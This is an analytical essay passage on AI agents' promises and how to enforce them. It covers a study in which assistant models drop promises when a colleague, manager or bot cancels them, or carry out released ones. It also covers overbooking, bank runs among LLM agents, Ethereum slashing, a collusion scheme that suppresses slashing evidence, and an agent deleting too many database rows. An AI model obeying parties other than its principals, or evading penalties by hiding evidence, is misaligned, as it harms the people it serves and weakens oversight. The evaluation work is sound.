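The rules help little if agents drop promises on anyone's word, or keep promises that the promisee has released them from. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors in a simulated office chat. A team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering 12 monitor arms when the vendor's quote arrives, and the assistant promises to do it. A later cancellation may come from the requester, a colleague whom the requester has named to decide, another colleague, the requester's manager or a bot. It may be direct, a hint or a second-hand report. In other versions, a colleague claims that the task is impossible, or the requester cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all. The condition is met either shortly afterwards or after twenty more steps of unrelated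 chat.

The results come from the 1,080 of 1,440 scripted episodes that the researchers did not use for tuning. The table gives six models' error rates, in per cent, when nobody had told the models who may cancel.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Dropped one on a colleague's or bot's word, without asking the requester | Kept one after a valid release | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" |
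|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 61 | 32 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 18 | 67 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 19 | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 64 | 4 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 58 | 21 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 28 | 0 | 8 |

The first column is a baseline for forgetting. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled as when someone had, so it was mostly forgetting them. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% comes entirely from one badly written task, in which the model had to post an announcement but wasn't given the text.

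The two Qwen models made opposite mistakes. The smaller one acknowledged a cancellation but carried out the task anyway a few messages later. The larger one kept track of the conversation but followed instructions from anyone in it. It dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague directly cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Sol was more careful with a colleague's second-hand report, which it checked with the requester 89% of the time, but it never checked a report from the manager.

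Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions saying that only the requester or someone they name can cancel a promise, that a manager has no such authority by default, and that in any other case the assistant should ask the requester. Unauthorised drops fell from 64% to 21% for the larger Qwen model and from 28% to 1% for Sol. The added paragraph did not stop models from keeping promises that had been released. The smaller Qwen model still kept 62% of them, and GPT-6 Luna's rate rose from 21% to 49%.

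Showing the models a list of open promises and whom they were owed to also made results worse in some cases. With the list, Gemma kept 74% of the promises it had been released from, up from 53%, because the list still showed a promise as open after the requester had cancelled it. Once the list also recorded releases, the rate fell to 32%. An agent that looks up a promise in a shared log should therefore get any release along with it.

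In the last experiment, the agents kept their own ledger of promises. With it, three models almost stopped keeping promises after being released from them, and the smaller Qwen model's rate fell from 67% to 6%. But without the rule about who may cancel, the agents recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42% to 85% of runs and then acted on them. The ledger and the rule worked best together. GPT-6 Luna got 83% of episodes right with both, compared with 49% with the rule alone and 43% with the ledger alone. The other four models improved less over the rule alone, and their gains could be due to chance.

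A signed log would keep out false releases, since a bystander does not have the requester's key, but it could not make an agent act on the releases recorded there. Llama recorded 97% of valid releases in its ledger and still carried out 24% of the released promises. When the smaller Qwen model and Gemma reasoned before answering, they carried out far fewer released promises but, without the rule, dropped more promises after a bystander's false release. The tests used scripted colleagues and office favours, with no money at stake, and most of the models were small.

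### Revocable and firm offers

Before B accepts, the seller has only made an offer, which it can usually withdraw without B's signature. This gets difficult when messages cross. In *Brauer v. Shaw*, an American case of 1897 about space for cattle on steamships, the shippers telegraphed their acceptance of an offer at 12:28. The steamship side telegraphed a withdrawal at 1:00, before the acceptance had reached it, and the withdrawal arrived at 1:43. Holmes held that it came too late, because a withdrawal counts only once the other side has notice of it. He added that it would be "monstrous" if selling the goods to somebody else, unknown to the person considering the offer, could undo that person's acceptance. According to CISG-online's *Art. 16 CISG*, the UN convention on international sales similarly requires the withdrawal to arrive before the other side sends its acceptance.

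A firm offer is one that the seller cannot withdraw for a stated time. In the English case of Dickinson v Dodds, a man offered to sell his house, with the offer open until 9 a.m. on 12 June, but sold it to somebody else the day before. The court held that the offer ended once the would-be buyer heard of the sale, according to Australian Contract Law's *Dickinson v Dodds*. New York law now protects some buyers more. Under New York State Senate's *Section 2-205. Firm Offers*, a merchant that promises in a signed writing to keep an offer for goods open is bound for the stated time, up to three months. Since June 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205*, the text has said "signed record" instead of "signed writing", which suits a log entry better. Machine-hours may not count as goods, so different rules might apply to their seller.

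A buyer would want a firm offer because it is risky to spend money investigating a deal that the seller can withdraw at any moment, as Mather explains in *Firm Offers Under the UCC and the CISG*. A log should label each offer as firm or revocable. Firm offers take up capacity until they expire, because the buyer alone decides whether they become binding. Revocable offers don't have to take up capacity, so the seller can offer the same 60 hours to five buyers. But two of them might accept within the same minute, and under Holmes's reasoning the seller would owe both. The seller could avoid this by stating in each offer that only the first acceptance in the log counts.

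### Replace-by-fee in Bitcoin

Bitcoin needed a rule for when a sender may revise a payment. A new payment waits, sometimes for hours, until a miner includes it in a block. If the fee is too low, the sender can sign a second version that spends the same coin and pays the miner more. This is called replace-by-fee, and it is a sensible way to speed up a payment. But the second version can also send the coin back to the sender, which is a double-spend if a shop has already handed over goods for the first payment.

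Calgary Police Service's *Seeking public assistance in cybercrime investigation* (2019) describes a fraud of this kind. A group allegedly took cash from bitcoin kiosks 112 times in eleven days and cancelled each payment before the company processed it, which cost the company $195,000. The police did not say how the group cancelled the payments.

Developers first tried to protect recipients by requiring every replacement to pay the original recipients at least as much. This made revisions larger and less private, and some wallets could not make them at all. Harding and Todd (2015), in *Opt-in Full Replace-by-Fee Signaling*, instead proposed that senders mark payments they might want to revise as replaceable, so that the recipient can ignore such a payment until it is in a block. Computers on the network could still refuse to replace unmarked payments.

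Some shops relied on that refusal. Bitrefill, an online shop that handled 1,500 to 2,000 ordinary bitcoin payments a day, accepted many unmarked payments immediately. Its chief executive, arguing against making every payment replaceable, recalled about one successful fraud in eight years (Kotliar (2022), in *[Opt-in full-RBF] Zero-conf apps in immediate danger*). In October 2024, version 28.0 of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, began allowing replacement of any payment by default, and Bitcoin Optech's *Replace-by-fee (RBF)* records that developers also removed the setting for turning this off. Bitrefill had already stopped accepting unconfirmed payments in August or September 2023, though Towns (2025), in the same thread as Kotliar, found no stated reason.

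Labelling a payment as not for replacement no longer protects anybody. In a discussion opened by rkrux (2026), in *[BIP Proposal] Removal of BIP 125 RBF signalling in wallet transactions*, another developer pointed out that some senders still use this label but could easily replace the payments anyway. Marking a promise to A as "final" would likewise not protect A unless the log's rules exclude any replacement that A has not signed.

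### Coerced releases, constant revision and backdating

A's signature on a release is evidence that A's key signed it, but not that A agreed freely. A seller that supplies A every week could threaten to stop unless A gives up Friday's hours, or could invent a breakdown. A's agent might also sign because the seller asked. Models in the office test readily obeyed direct requests, though those models were the promisors. For large bookings, A's principal could require its own approval before a release is signed. The log's rules could also require each release to state what A received for it. One release proves little, but a monitor can report a pattern, such as a third of a seller's buyers releasing it just before delivery whenever prices are high.

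Revision can be profitable even when no single change breaks a rule. Kotliar worried less about outright fraud than about customers who pay with a low fee and watch the exchange rate. Suppose a customer owes $100 in bitcoin, and bitcoin rises by 10% while the payment waits. The customer can cancel and pay again with about 9% less bitcoin. If the price falls, the customer lets the first payment stand. The shop has in effect given a free option to every customer with a suitable wallet. A seller that may withdraw B's booking until Thursday has the same advantage over B if prices rise. B can ask for a firm offer or a lower price, and the log can charge for each change, much as Harding and Todd require a higher fee for a replacement. A charge that covers only the cost of filing won't deter a seller who stands to gain hundreds of dollars.

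Backdating is the easiest of the three to prevent. A seller caught with 130 hours promised might pay A to sign a release dated Monday. That date should have no effect, since under the third rule a release takes effect only when a witnessed checkpoint covers it. A dishonest operator can still choose the order of entries that arrive between two checkpoints, and could place A's release ahead of B's promise. This reordering could be worth paying for when checkpoints are a day apart, but is worth very little when they are a second apart.

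## When promising more than one can deliver is efficient

A's release frees hours that the seller can sell to B. Often a seller can predict that some buyers won't use their hours, but not which ones. If each buyer turns up nine times in ten, a seller that never promises more than its 100 hours leaves about ten idle every Friday, even though other buyers want them. Selling a few extra hours would serve more people. A monitor that only adds up promises would report every seller that does this as overcommitted, even when its customers are better off.

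### A worked example of overbooking

Suppose the seller sells its hours singly, at $10 each, to 105 buyers. They pay in advance, get no refund if they stay away, and each turns up with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Somebody goes short only if more than 100 turn up, which means four or fewer no-shows. The chance of exactly k no-shows is

C(105, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(105, k) is the number of ways to choose k buyers out of 105. Adding this up for k from 0 to 4 gives 1.67%. With k no-shows the seller turns away 5 − k buyers, so the expected number turned away is 0.0235, or about one buyer every 43 Fridays.

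The five extra sales bring in $50. They pay for themselves as long as each disappointed buyer receives less than 50 / 0.0235, or about $2,130, which is 213 times the price. A careful seller would evaluate each extra sale separately, because the risk rises quickly with each one.

| Hours sold | Chance that somebody goes short | Expected number turned away | Compensation at which the last sale breaks even |
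|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1.7% | 0.02 | 62 times the price |
| 107 | 8.1% | 0.14 | 13 times |
| 109 | 23% | 0.49 | 4.7 times |
| 110 | 33% | 0.79 | 3.3 times |

If compensation is four times the price, the seller profits most by selling 109, and at least one buyer goes without on almost one Friday in four. The most profitable number to sell can therefore lead to frequent failures, and lower compensation makes them more frequent.

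These results assume that buyers decide independently whether to turn up. Suppose instead that one Friday in ten falls just before a deadline and everyone turns up, while on other Fridays each buyer turns up with probability 8/9. The seller's long-run average attendance would still be 0.9. But with 105 hours sold, the chance that at least one buyer is turned away is now 10.6%, the expected number turned away is 0.51, and the last sale breaks even at about nine times the price instead of 62 times.

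Overselling to only a few buyers is worse still. If two buyers had booked 70 and 35 hours, the total would again be 105, but both would turn up 81% of the time. Selling 130 hours to A and B has the same weakness, and no plausible no-show rate would justify it.

### Airlines and volunteers

For decades, airlines have sold more confirmed seats than their planes have. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Oversales and Denied Boarding Compensation* (2008) recounts that in the 1960s the American regulator recognised an "inherent unfairness" in this practice but chose to reduce the number of people turned away instead of banning it. Airlines must still disclose the practice, and the notice in the current rule, eCFR's *Oversales*, warns of "a slight chance that a seat will not be available".

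In 1968, the economist Julian Simon proposed a way to choose who stays behind when a flight is oversold. Each passenger would write down the lowest sum he would accept for waiting for the next flight, and the airline would pay the lowest bidder in cash. Conversable Economist's *Julian Simon's "Almost Practical Solution to Airline Overbooking"* (2017) reprints much of his two-page note. Simon predicted that airlines would refuse, mainly because an auction would seem crass. About a decade later, after a pitch to the regulator Alfred Kahn, the government required airlines to ask for volunteers, using any incentive they liked. Simon (1994), in *The Airline Oversales Auction Plan*, reported that overselling had since increased while involuntary removals had fallen sharply. He was judging his own idea, but current figures are consistent with his account.

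US airlines carried 231.7 million passengers from April to June 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026), 70,998 people gave up seats on oversold flights voluntarily and 3,376 lost them involuntarily. The involuntary rate was 0.15 per 10,000 passengers, down from 0.33 a year earlier. Including volunteers, about 3.2 per 10,000 passengers did not get the seat they had booked, close to the 2.5 per 10,000 arriving buyers in the example with 105 hours sold.

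Delta's network had 27,806 passengers volunteer to give up their seats and turned nobody away against their will, while Frontier had 498 volunteers and 1,016 involuntary cases among far fewer passengers. In October 2026 American Airlines told gate staff to keep raising their offers until somebody accepts, according to an internal memo described in McCarthy's *American Airlines Is Ending Involuntary Denied Boarding*. One traveller in Newsday's *How to avoid getting bumped on an airplane* (2026) accepted $600 in gift cards to take a flight that left 90 minutes later.

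When nobody volunteers to give up a seat, US rules set the minimum compensation for bumped passengers. On a domestic flight, a passenger who will arrive one to two hours late is due twice the fare, up to $1,075, and one who will arrive later is due four times the fare, up to $2,150. There are exceptions, including delays of under an hour, and passengers may refuse the money and sue. Legal scholars have criticised a uniform formula. Blanchard's *Terminal 250*, written when the maximum was $400, called such damages inefficient. The fare is a poor guide to what a seat is worth to someone travelling to a wedding, while an auction at least lets the passengers who mind least identify themselves.

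A shortage can also arise without overbooking. In 2017, everyone with a ticket for a United flight reportedly had a seat before the airline decided it wanted seats for its own employees. Security officers then dragged a passenger off the plane. The Congressional Research Service (2017) explained that the airline's decision made the flight oversold under the rules. A log should likewise treat a seller as oversold if it creates a shortage by withdrawing hours for its own use.

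### Efficient breach

In Simon's auction, the airline pays passengers who agree to give up their seats. Some economists and lawyers argue that a seller should sometimes break a promise without asking. Suppose A has paid $700 for 70 machine-hours that are worth $900 to it, and C then offers $1,500 for the same hours. The seller could sell to C, pay A $900 and end up $600 better off than if it had kept its promise. A would be no worse off, and the hours would go to C, which values them more. This is called efficient breach. It fits Holmes's remark in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract at common law means a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it.

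The argument works only if A is paid its full loss, which the seller doesn't know. A may have lost a customer of its own, and may never recover what it spends on going to court. A seller that guesses $750 will break promises it should have kept. The legal scholar Daniel Friedmann objected in 1989 that the profit from C's offer belongs to A, which had bought the hours and could have resold them. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that letting people pay to break a promise is hard to reconcile with the moral duty to keep it.

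These objections are stronger between AI agents than between people. Two agents can negotiate a release in seconds, which weakens the common defence that breach saves the time and effort of negotiating. The seller's agent can tell A that it has a better offer and ask what A would want for its hours. If A asks for $1,100, then A, C and the seller all gain, and nobody has to estimate A's loss. Breach without asking is then hard to justify, unless A cannot be reached in time.

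### Overcommitted computers

Data centre operators also sell or assign more capacity than they have. Customers reserve enough for their busiest moment but usually use less, and their busy moments rarely coincide. Google tested policies that predicted each machine's peak use and assigned extra work to the remaining capacity. Bashir and co-authors reported in 2021 that, on machines running Google's internal services, this raised usable processor capacity by 10% to 16% compared with no overcommitment.

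The consequences of a wrong prediction depend on the resource. Programs that together demand too much processor time all run more slowly, but if they run out of memory, the operating system may have to stop one of them, and its user may lose hours of work. A seller of machine-hours can therefore oversell more when jobs can wait until Saturday than when they must finish on Friday.

### Banks and runs

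In fractional-reserve banking, a bank promises depositors their money on demand but keeps only a fraction of it in cash and lends out the rest. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains why this arrangement is useful and why it can collapse.

Suppose 100 people have $100 each. An investment doubles their money after two years but returns only the original sum if they withdraw after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money after a year, and nobody knows in advance who. If each person invests alone, those 25 get $100 each and the others get $200 each.

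A bank can pool $100 from each of 100 savers and promise $120 to anyone who withdraws after a year. If only the 25 who need their money then withdraw it, the bank pays out $3,000 and the remaining $7,000 doubles to $14,000, which gives the other 75 about $187 each. The average payout is $170, down from $175 without the bank, but a cautious saver may accept that in return for getting more if they need the money early. A bank that promised only $100 after a year would be safe from runs, but savers could get that much without a bank.

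After one year, though, depositors can claim $12,000 and the bank can raise only $10,000. If everyone withdraws at once, the first 83 get their $120, the next gets $40 and the last 16 get nothing. A depositor who can wait does better by waiting if fewer than two-thirds of depositors withdraw, and better by withdrawing if more do. Depositors' expectations are therefore self-fulfilling, and a healthy bank can fail if they expect a run. Diamond and Dybvig write that the change in expectations behind a run "could depend on almost anything".

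One remedy is to stop paying after the first 25 withdrawals. Depositors who can wait then know that their $187 is safe and have no reason to queue. This works fully only if the bank can predict how many people will need money early. If it can't, in the model, deposit insurance backed by a government's power to tax works better.

### Rules for a probabilistic promise

These cases suggest when overselling is acceptable. Buyers know about it, failures are rare and mostly independent, whoever goes short receives compensation, and the seller holds reserves to pay it. A.I.G.'s hidden sales of protection met none of these conditions. A log could let sellers label a promise as probabilistic and require terms like these:

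| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Probabilistic |
| Stated failure rate | At most 1 in 1,000 hours that buyers claim |
| Compensation | $100 for each missing hour, paid the same day |
| Who goes short | Volunteers first, then the latest bookings |
| Reserve | $100 for each hour sold beyond capacity |

With 105 hours sold, a reserve of $500 covers the worst case. Each buyer has then bought "one hour or $100", and the promises don't conflict because the seller can always keep all 105. Without the reserve, they conflict because the seller might have neither the hour nor the money. Someone also has to verify that the seller hasn't pledged the same $500 elsewhere.

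The monitor needs a different test for these promises. If D is the number of hours that buyers claim on Friday, C the capacity and r the stated failure rate, the monitor checks that

E[max(0, D − C)] / E[D] ≤ r,

where E means the expected value. The top is the expected number of hours the seller can't supply, and the bottom is the expected number claimed. With 105 independent buyers the result is about 1 in 4,000, which passes. With the deadline on one Friday in ten it is 1 in 186, and with two buyers of 70 and 35 hours it is 1 in 23. Firm promises still count in full, so a firm sale of 70 hours to A leaves only 30 to oversell.

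At $100 in compensation, the seller would profit from selling up to 107 hours, but the stated rate limits it to 106.

The right probabilities are hard to find. The seller has a reason to exaggerate no-shows, so the log should hold signed records of who turned up. Even accurate records can mislead. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent bookings without a failure, or about 32 Fridays of bookings. A deadline that brought everyone out on one Friday in fifty would be enough to exceed that rate, but more likely than not it would fall on none of those 32 Fridays. The monitor should therefore also require the reserve to cover the case where everyone turns up.

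### Could publication cause a run?

A public log would show buyers that the seller has promised 105% of its capacity. If the hours are for a fixed date, buyers have little reason to rush to claim them, because a buyer with no work that day gains nothing by turning up, unless it hopes to collect the compensation. Prepaid hours that buyers can use at any time are more like bank deposits. If customers see that the seller has issued far more credits than it can honour this month, they may rush to use theirs before others do.

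Publishing the ratio doesn't make a run inevitable. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, everybody already knows that the bank cannot pay all depositors at once, and a run can still be avoided. The danger comes from what each depositor expects the others to do, and a live feed of withdrawals could easily change those expectations.

Language models seem prone to such runs. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with fifteen depositors over twelve rounds, using seven leading models. The bank could survive if depositors stayed, but it failed in 77% of episodes, and with four of the models it failed every time. The depositors could not communicate, and saw only their own position and the bank's overall finances, one round late. No version of the experiment hid those finances, so the results can't show whether publishing them caused the runs, but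 they do suggest that publication alone won't prevent runs. The researchers also chose settings in which failure was a real possibility, and gave all depositors in an episode the same model, so the 77% failure rate is not a forecast for real markets.

The failure rate fell to 26% when depositors could form coalitions whose members made binding promises not to withdraw without notice. The coalitions paid their members nothing, and they worked when many joined early. Compensation for losses also seems to reduce withdrawals. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), another simulation with language models, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones.

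A log can lower the risk by removing the reward for claiming first. If too many customers claim their credits at once, the rules could divide the available hours proportionally or by lottery and cover unmet claims from the reserve. The log should also show the reserve beside the ratio, because "105% sold" is more alarming to buyers who don't know that money is already set aside to cover the extra 5%.

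## Bonds and penalties for signing conflicting statements

The reserve behind each oversold hour compensates buyers who knew the risk. Deposited money can also deter a seller from signing two conflicting statements for one slot. A bond is money a participant deposits as security, and slashing automatically takes some or all of it when somebody proves a violation. The Ethereum blockchain has used bonds and slashing since December 2020, with far more money at stake than any market of AI agents is likely to need.

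### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum runs on proof of stake, so validators must deposit at least 32 ETH, its currency, before they can vote on which blocks belong to its history. At the end of September 2026, they had 43.8 million ETH on deposit, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026).

Each vote links two milestones, which are blocks at regular intervals. The source is a milestone that the validator regards as settled, and the target is a later one that it wants to add. Two kinds of voting are offences:

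- **Double vote.** The validator votes for two different blocks as milestone 13.
- **Surround vote.** The validator signs one vote from milestone 12 to 13 and another from 10 to 15, so that the longer link encloses the shorter one.

The surround vote looks harmless until one knows how a block becomes final. Milestone 12 is final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted to link it to 13. A rival history without that block needs either double votes or votes that jump over it, such as 10 to 15. A validator that signs both links has helped to settle a block and then to erase it. With s and t for the heights of source and target, *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) states the rule for two different votes by one validator as

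t₁ = t₂ or s₁ < s₂ < t₂ < t₁.

Validators also may not propose two blocks for the same slot, which on Ethereum lasts twelve seconds.

Two signed votes are enough to prove an offence. Anyone can verify both signatures and compare four numbers without knowing which history is correct. If two conflicting blocks both become final, two groups, each holding at least two-thirds of the stake, have signed, and they overlap by at least a third of the stake. Every validator in the overlap has left proof of an offence. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) calls this accountable safety, and its definition also requires that the probability of the proof identifying an honest validator be negligible.

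The penalty has two parts. Under the rules in Ethereum's *Electra*, part of the Pectra upgrade of 2025, a validator with balance B loses

B/4096 + B × min(1, 3S/T),

where T is all the ETH at stake and S is the stake of every validator slashed within about 18 days before or after. The validator pays the first part immediately and the second about 18 days later. For a validator with 32 ETH and the September 2026 total, the formula gives these losses:

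| Stake slashed in the same period | Loss for a 32 ETH validator |
|---|---|
| This validator only | 0.008 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.97 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH |
| A third or more | All 32 ETH |

A validator that signs conflicting votes alone has probably been careless, but validators holding a third of the stake can break the system by doing so together. Before Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, the immediate penalty was 1/32 of a validator's balance, or 1 ETH for most validators. The upgrade also let operators merge validators into larger ones of up to 2,048 ETH, and under the old rule a single mistake would have cost a validator of that maximum size 64 ETH.

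### Who gets slashed

Slashing is rare and mostly accidental. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) reports 248 cases up to May 2023, 230 involving votes and 18 involving block proposals. Other participants identified 81% of the offences within ten slots, or two minutes. By September 2025 the total had reached 525, according to Migalabs data cited in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the validators that had ever made a deposit.

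Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributes all 414 slashings up to February 2024, as far as the company knows, to operational errors. Typically, an operator runs the same key on two machines, which then vote independently. Unlock Blockchain traces the slashing of 39 validators on 10 September 2025 to routine maintenance at one staking company and to duplicate set-ups left by a migration at another. The record therefore shows that automatic penalties can work for years with few disputes. It is weak evidence about deterrence, because nobody knows how many validators would have cheated without the penalties.

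Two copies of a selling agent that share a key but no memory would make the same mistake as those operators. Signing software that records which slots it has used and blocks further signatures for them would prevent most such accidents. The second part of Ethereum's formula would transfer less well. If a faulty model release made a thousand unrelated sellers double-book on the same day, the formula would punish them as if they had colluded. Raising a seller's penalty with the number of times that seller sold the same slot makes more sense.

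### Signatures that reveal the signer's key

Bitcoin's simple contract language cannot compare two statements and seize a deposit. *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, 2015) works around this with accountable assertions, which are short proofs attached to statements. If a signer makes assertions for two different statements in the same slot, the two assertions together reveal the key to the signer's deposit.

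A small example shows the mechanism. The signer has a secret key k, and each slot has its own hidden number c. To attach the statement with number x to that slot, the signer publishes a number r for which

x + kr = c.

Readers can check the equation through public values that conceal k and c. Suppose k = 3 and c = 9, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The seller books machine 5 for A with x = 2 and r = 6, since 2 + 18 = 20, which leaves 9. It then books the machine for B with x = 5 and r = 5, since 5 + 15 is also 20. Either booking alone is compatible with every possible key. Together they give

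2 + 6k = 5 + 5k,

so k = 3, and whoever has seen both bookings can now sign as the seller. Real keys have about 77 digits, and a tree of such values lets one short public key cover every slot. Creating an assertion took about 9 milliseconds on a 2015-era laptop and checking it took 4. Each assertion is about 4 kilobytes long.

The key is worth having because it opens a Bitcoin deposit that the seller cannot withdraw before a set date. If the deposit names a beneficiary, only somebody with both the seller's key and the beneficiary's key can spend it before then. A and B would pass the extracted key to the beneficiary, who takes the money. Without a named beneficiary, any Bitcoin miner can claim the deposit after it expires, including the seller if it also mines. To impose an expected penalty P on a seller with a fraction f of all mining power, the deposit d must satisfy

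d ≥ P(1 − f)/(1 − 2f).

A seller with a quarter of the mining power would have to deposit 1.5 times the intended penalty.

Ruffing and colleagues give the example of a bus company whose buses are offline during the day. A passenger could spend the same money on two buses, and the company would find out only at night, when the buses synchronise. With assertions, the company can then extract the passenger's key and take a deposit worth at least a day ticket. It also blacklists the passenger, who can therefore cheat for one day at most. The same method could penalise a log's operator for a split view, using the number of entries as the slot and the root as the statement.

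Double-authentication-preventing signatures, which Poettering and Stebila introduced in 2014, are related but stronger. They are full digital signatures that nobody but the signer can produce, and a signer who signs two different messages on one subject reveals the entire signing key. Ruffing and colleagues built a version that signs in 23 milliseconds, compared with about 6,700 for the original. This version is safe only if the signer generated its key honestly, which a dishonest seller might not do.

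A leaked key is an awkward punishment for a company, because anybody can then sign new promises in its name. The log would have to reject everything signed with the key once the proof appeared. Blockchains with richer contract languages avoid this problem, as Ruffing and colleagues acknowledge, because a contract can verify two ordinary signatures and confiscate the deposit. *COALESCE* (Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare, 2025) applies this to a conditional promise. A sender promises to pay an intermediary if the intermediary proves by a deadline that it has paid somebody else. If the sender signs another payment in the meantime, the intermediary can submit both records and the sender forfeits locked funds.

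### How large a bond has to be

Let G be what a seller gains by cheating, D its bond, and p the probability that somebody detects the violation and the penalty is actually carried out. Cheating is unprofitable on average if

pD > G, or D > G/p.

Suppose a seller has one item worth $500 and sells it to five buyers for $500 each. An honest seller would have collected $500, so the gain from cheating is the $2,000 from the four extra sales. If p, the probability of losing the bond, is 0.8, the bond must exceed 2,000/0.8 = $2,500. If the seller delivers to nobody and keeps the item, it gains $2,500 and the bond must exceed $3,125.

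With n buyers at price v, the requirement is D > (n − 1)v/p. The required D grows with n without limit, and an agent can talk to a thousand buyers as easily as to five.

| Buyers of the same $500 item | Gain from the extra sales | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | $625 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 50 | $24,500 | $30,625 |
| 1,000 | $499,500 | $624,375 |

Any fixed bond therefore fails once the seller can find enough buyers before anyone compares the signed statements. The probability of detection would rise with the number of buyers, but it cannot exceed 1, so the rise only increases the number of buyers the seller needs.

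A market can instead require a bond that grows with sales. If the seller has to lock slightly more than $625 for each buyer until delivery, every extra sale brings in $500 and adds more than $500 to the expected penalty. The log has to record which part of the bond backs which promise, or the seller could pledge the same $625 to every buyer. The bond is another resource that a seller can oversell, so the ordinary sum check applies to it. However, locking $625 for a $500 sale is a burden for an honest small business, especially when delivery is months away.

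Removing the gain from conflicting sales is often cheaper than requiring a bond. If buyers pay into an account that releases the money only on delivery, selling the item five times earns the seller nothing extra. Buyers who wait for a witnessed checkpoint before paying get much the same protection, because only the first buyer would pay. A bond is then mainly useful for losses that a refund does not cover, such as B's lost chance to buy from the supplier it turned away.

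### When offenders control the penalty

The probability p covers enforcement as well as detection. If buyers catch every double sale but the seller manages to withdraw its bond first in one case out of five, p is only 0.8. The problem is more serious on a proof-of-stake blockchain, because a slashing takes effect only when validators put the evidence in a block and make that block final, and those validators may be the ones being punished.

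Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, construct an attack from this. The usual argument for slashing is that a validator cannot double-spend alone, and that looking for accomplices means signing two conflicting blocks and hoping others follow. That signature already forfeits its stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang separate the search for accomplices from the offence:

1. Willing validators register with a public smart contract before a deadline. They sign only a statement of intent, which is not evidence of double-signing.
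2. After the deadline the contract adds up their voting weight. If it is below a threshold, the contract calls the attack off, and nobody has lost anything.
3. If the weight reaches the threshold, the members sign two conflicting blocks and make both final.
4. They keep all slashing evidence out of later blocks, include their own withdrawal requests, and carry on until they have their full stakes back.

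The paper calls the required weight the monopoly threshold, the smallest weight at which any coalition can both finalise conflicting blocks and choose which transactions enter the record. Causing a conflict alone takes less weight. If a block needs two-thirds of the votes, a coalition with two-thirds should be able to do both.

The main theorem assumes that each validator is either honest or profit-seeking, and that no validator knows which type the others are. If all the profit-seekers follow the plan, each gains a positive amount ε if there are enough of them and nothing if there are too few, and none can do better by deviating alone. This holds however small ε is, because in the model a validator that follows the plan never risks its stake. A validator with 32 ETH at stake would therefore join for a gain of 0.001 ETH.

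Two countermeasures fail in the model. Ethereum could pay members to inform on each other, but the contract can require each member to deposit at least as much as the member could earn by informing, and burn every deposit if anyone is slashed. Ethereum could also punish validators for registering, but they could register through anonymous accounts, and Ethereum could not then punish the owners without risking punishing innocent validators.

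Chung and Liu-Zhang describe the construction as idealised and not meant for deployment. It assumes that transactions cost nothing, that the coalition's transactions go through on time, and that the stake keeps its value after the attack, although a successful double-spend could easily crash the currency. The theorem shows that the attack is stable once profit-seekers expect each other to join, but not that they would expect this. If each expects the others to stay honest, nobody gains by registering. The paper also leaves out social slashing, in which people outside the protocol intervene, for example by restarting the chain without the attackers' stakes. The blockchain Solana has relied on this approach, which Helius describes as flexible but slow to coordinate.

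The result is a serious objection to the claim that $100 billion of stake provides $100 billion of security, but a much weaker one to bonds for AI agents. A company that sells machine-hours has no vote on what enters Ethereum's blocks, so it cannot suppress evidence against a bond it has deposited there. Sellers could suppress evidence if the largest of them ran the market's log, chose its witnesses and voted on penalties. The bond should therefore be held somewhere the sellers do not control, such as at a bank, with a court-supervised escrow agent or on a blockchain in which they have little voting power. It should also stay locked until some time after delivery, so that buyers can file their evidence before the seller can withdraw it.

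### Automatic payment and arbitration

Software can penalize a slot violation without interpreting the promise, as long as it first checks for a signed release and allows time for someone to report a stolen key. In most other disputes, somebody must decide what the words meant or what happened.

| Complaint | Evidence | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The seller booked machine 5 for both A and B on Friday | Two signed bookings, and no release | Software |
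| The seller promised 130 of its declared 100 hours | Signed promises and capacity statement | Software, if the promises are firm and in a fixed format |
| The seller sold "priority access" twice | The wording of both deals | An arbiter |
| The machines ran too slowly | The data centre's records | Software if the data centre signed the measurements, otherwise an arbiter |
| The seller's agent leaked B's data | Often unclear, with no limit on the loss | A court |

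Language models judge wording too unreliably to forfeit a bond by themselves, though one could prepare the file for a human arbiter.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a bond system for agents that damage data or run up bills. Before an agent may act, its operator registers a contract that specifies what the agent may touch, how to repair a mistake, what evidence counts, and how much the operator will pay. The operator also posts a bond. In the main example, an agent deletes too many rows from a customer's database. The operator restores a backup, and the contract then pays for the lost rows and downtime, up to $1,000 from a $10,000 bond.

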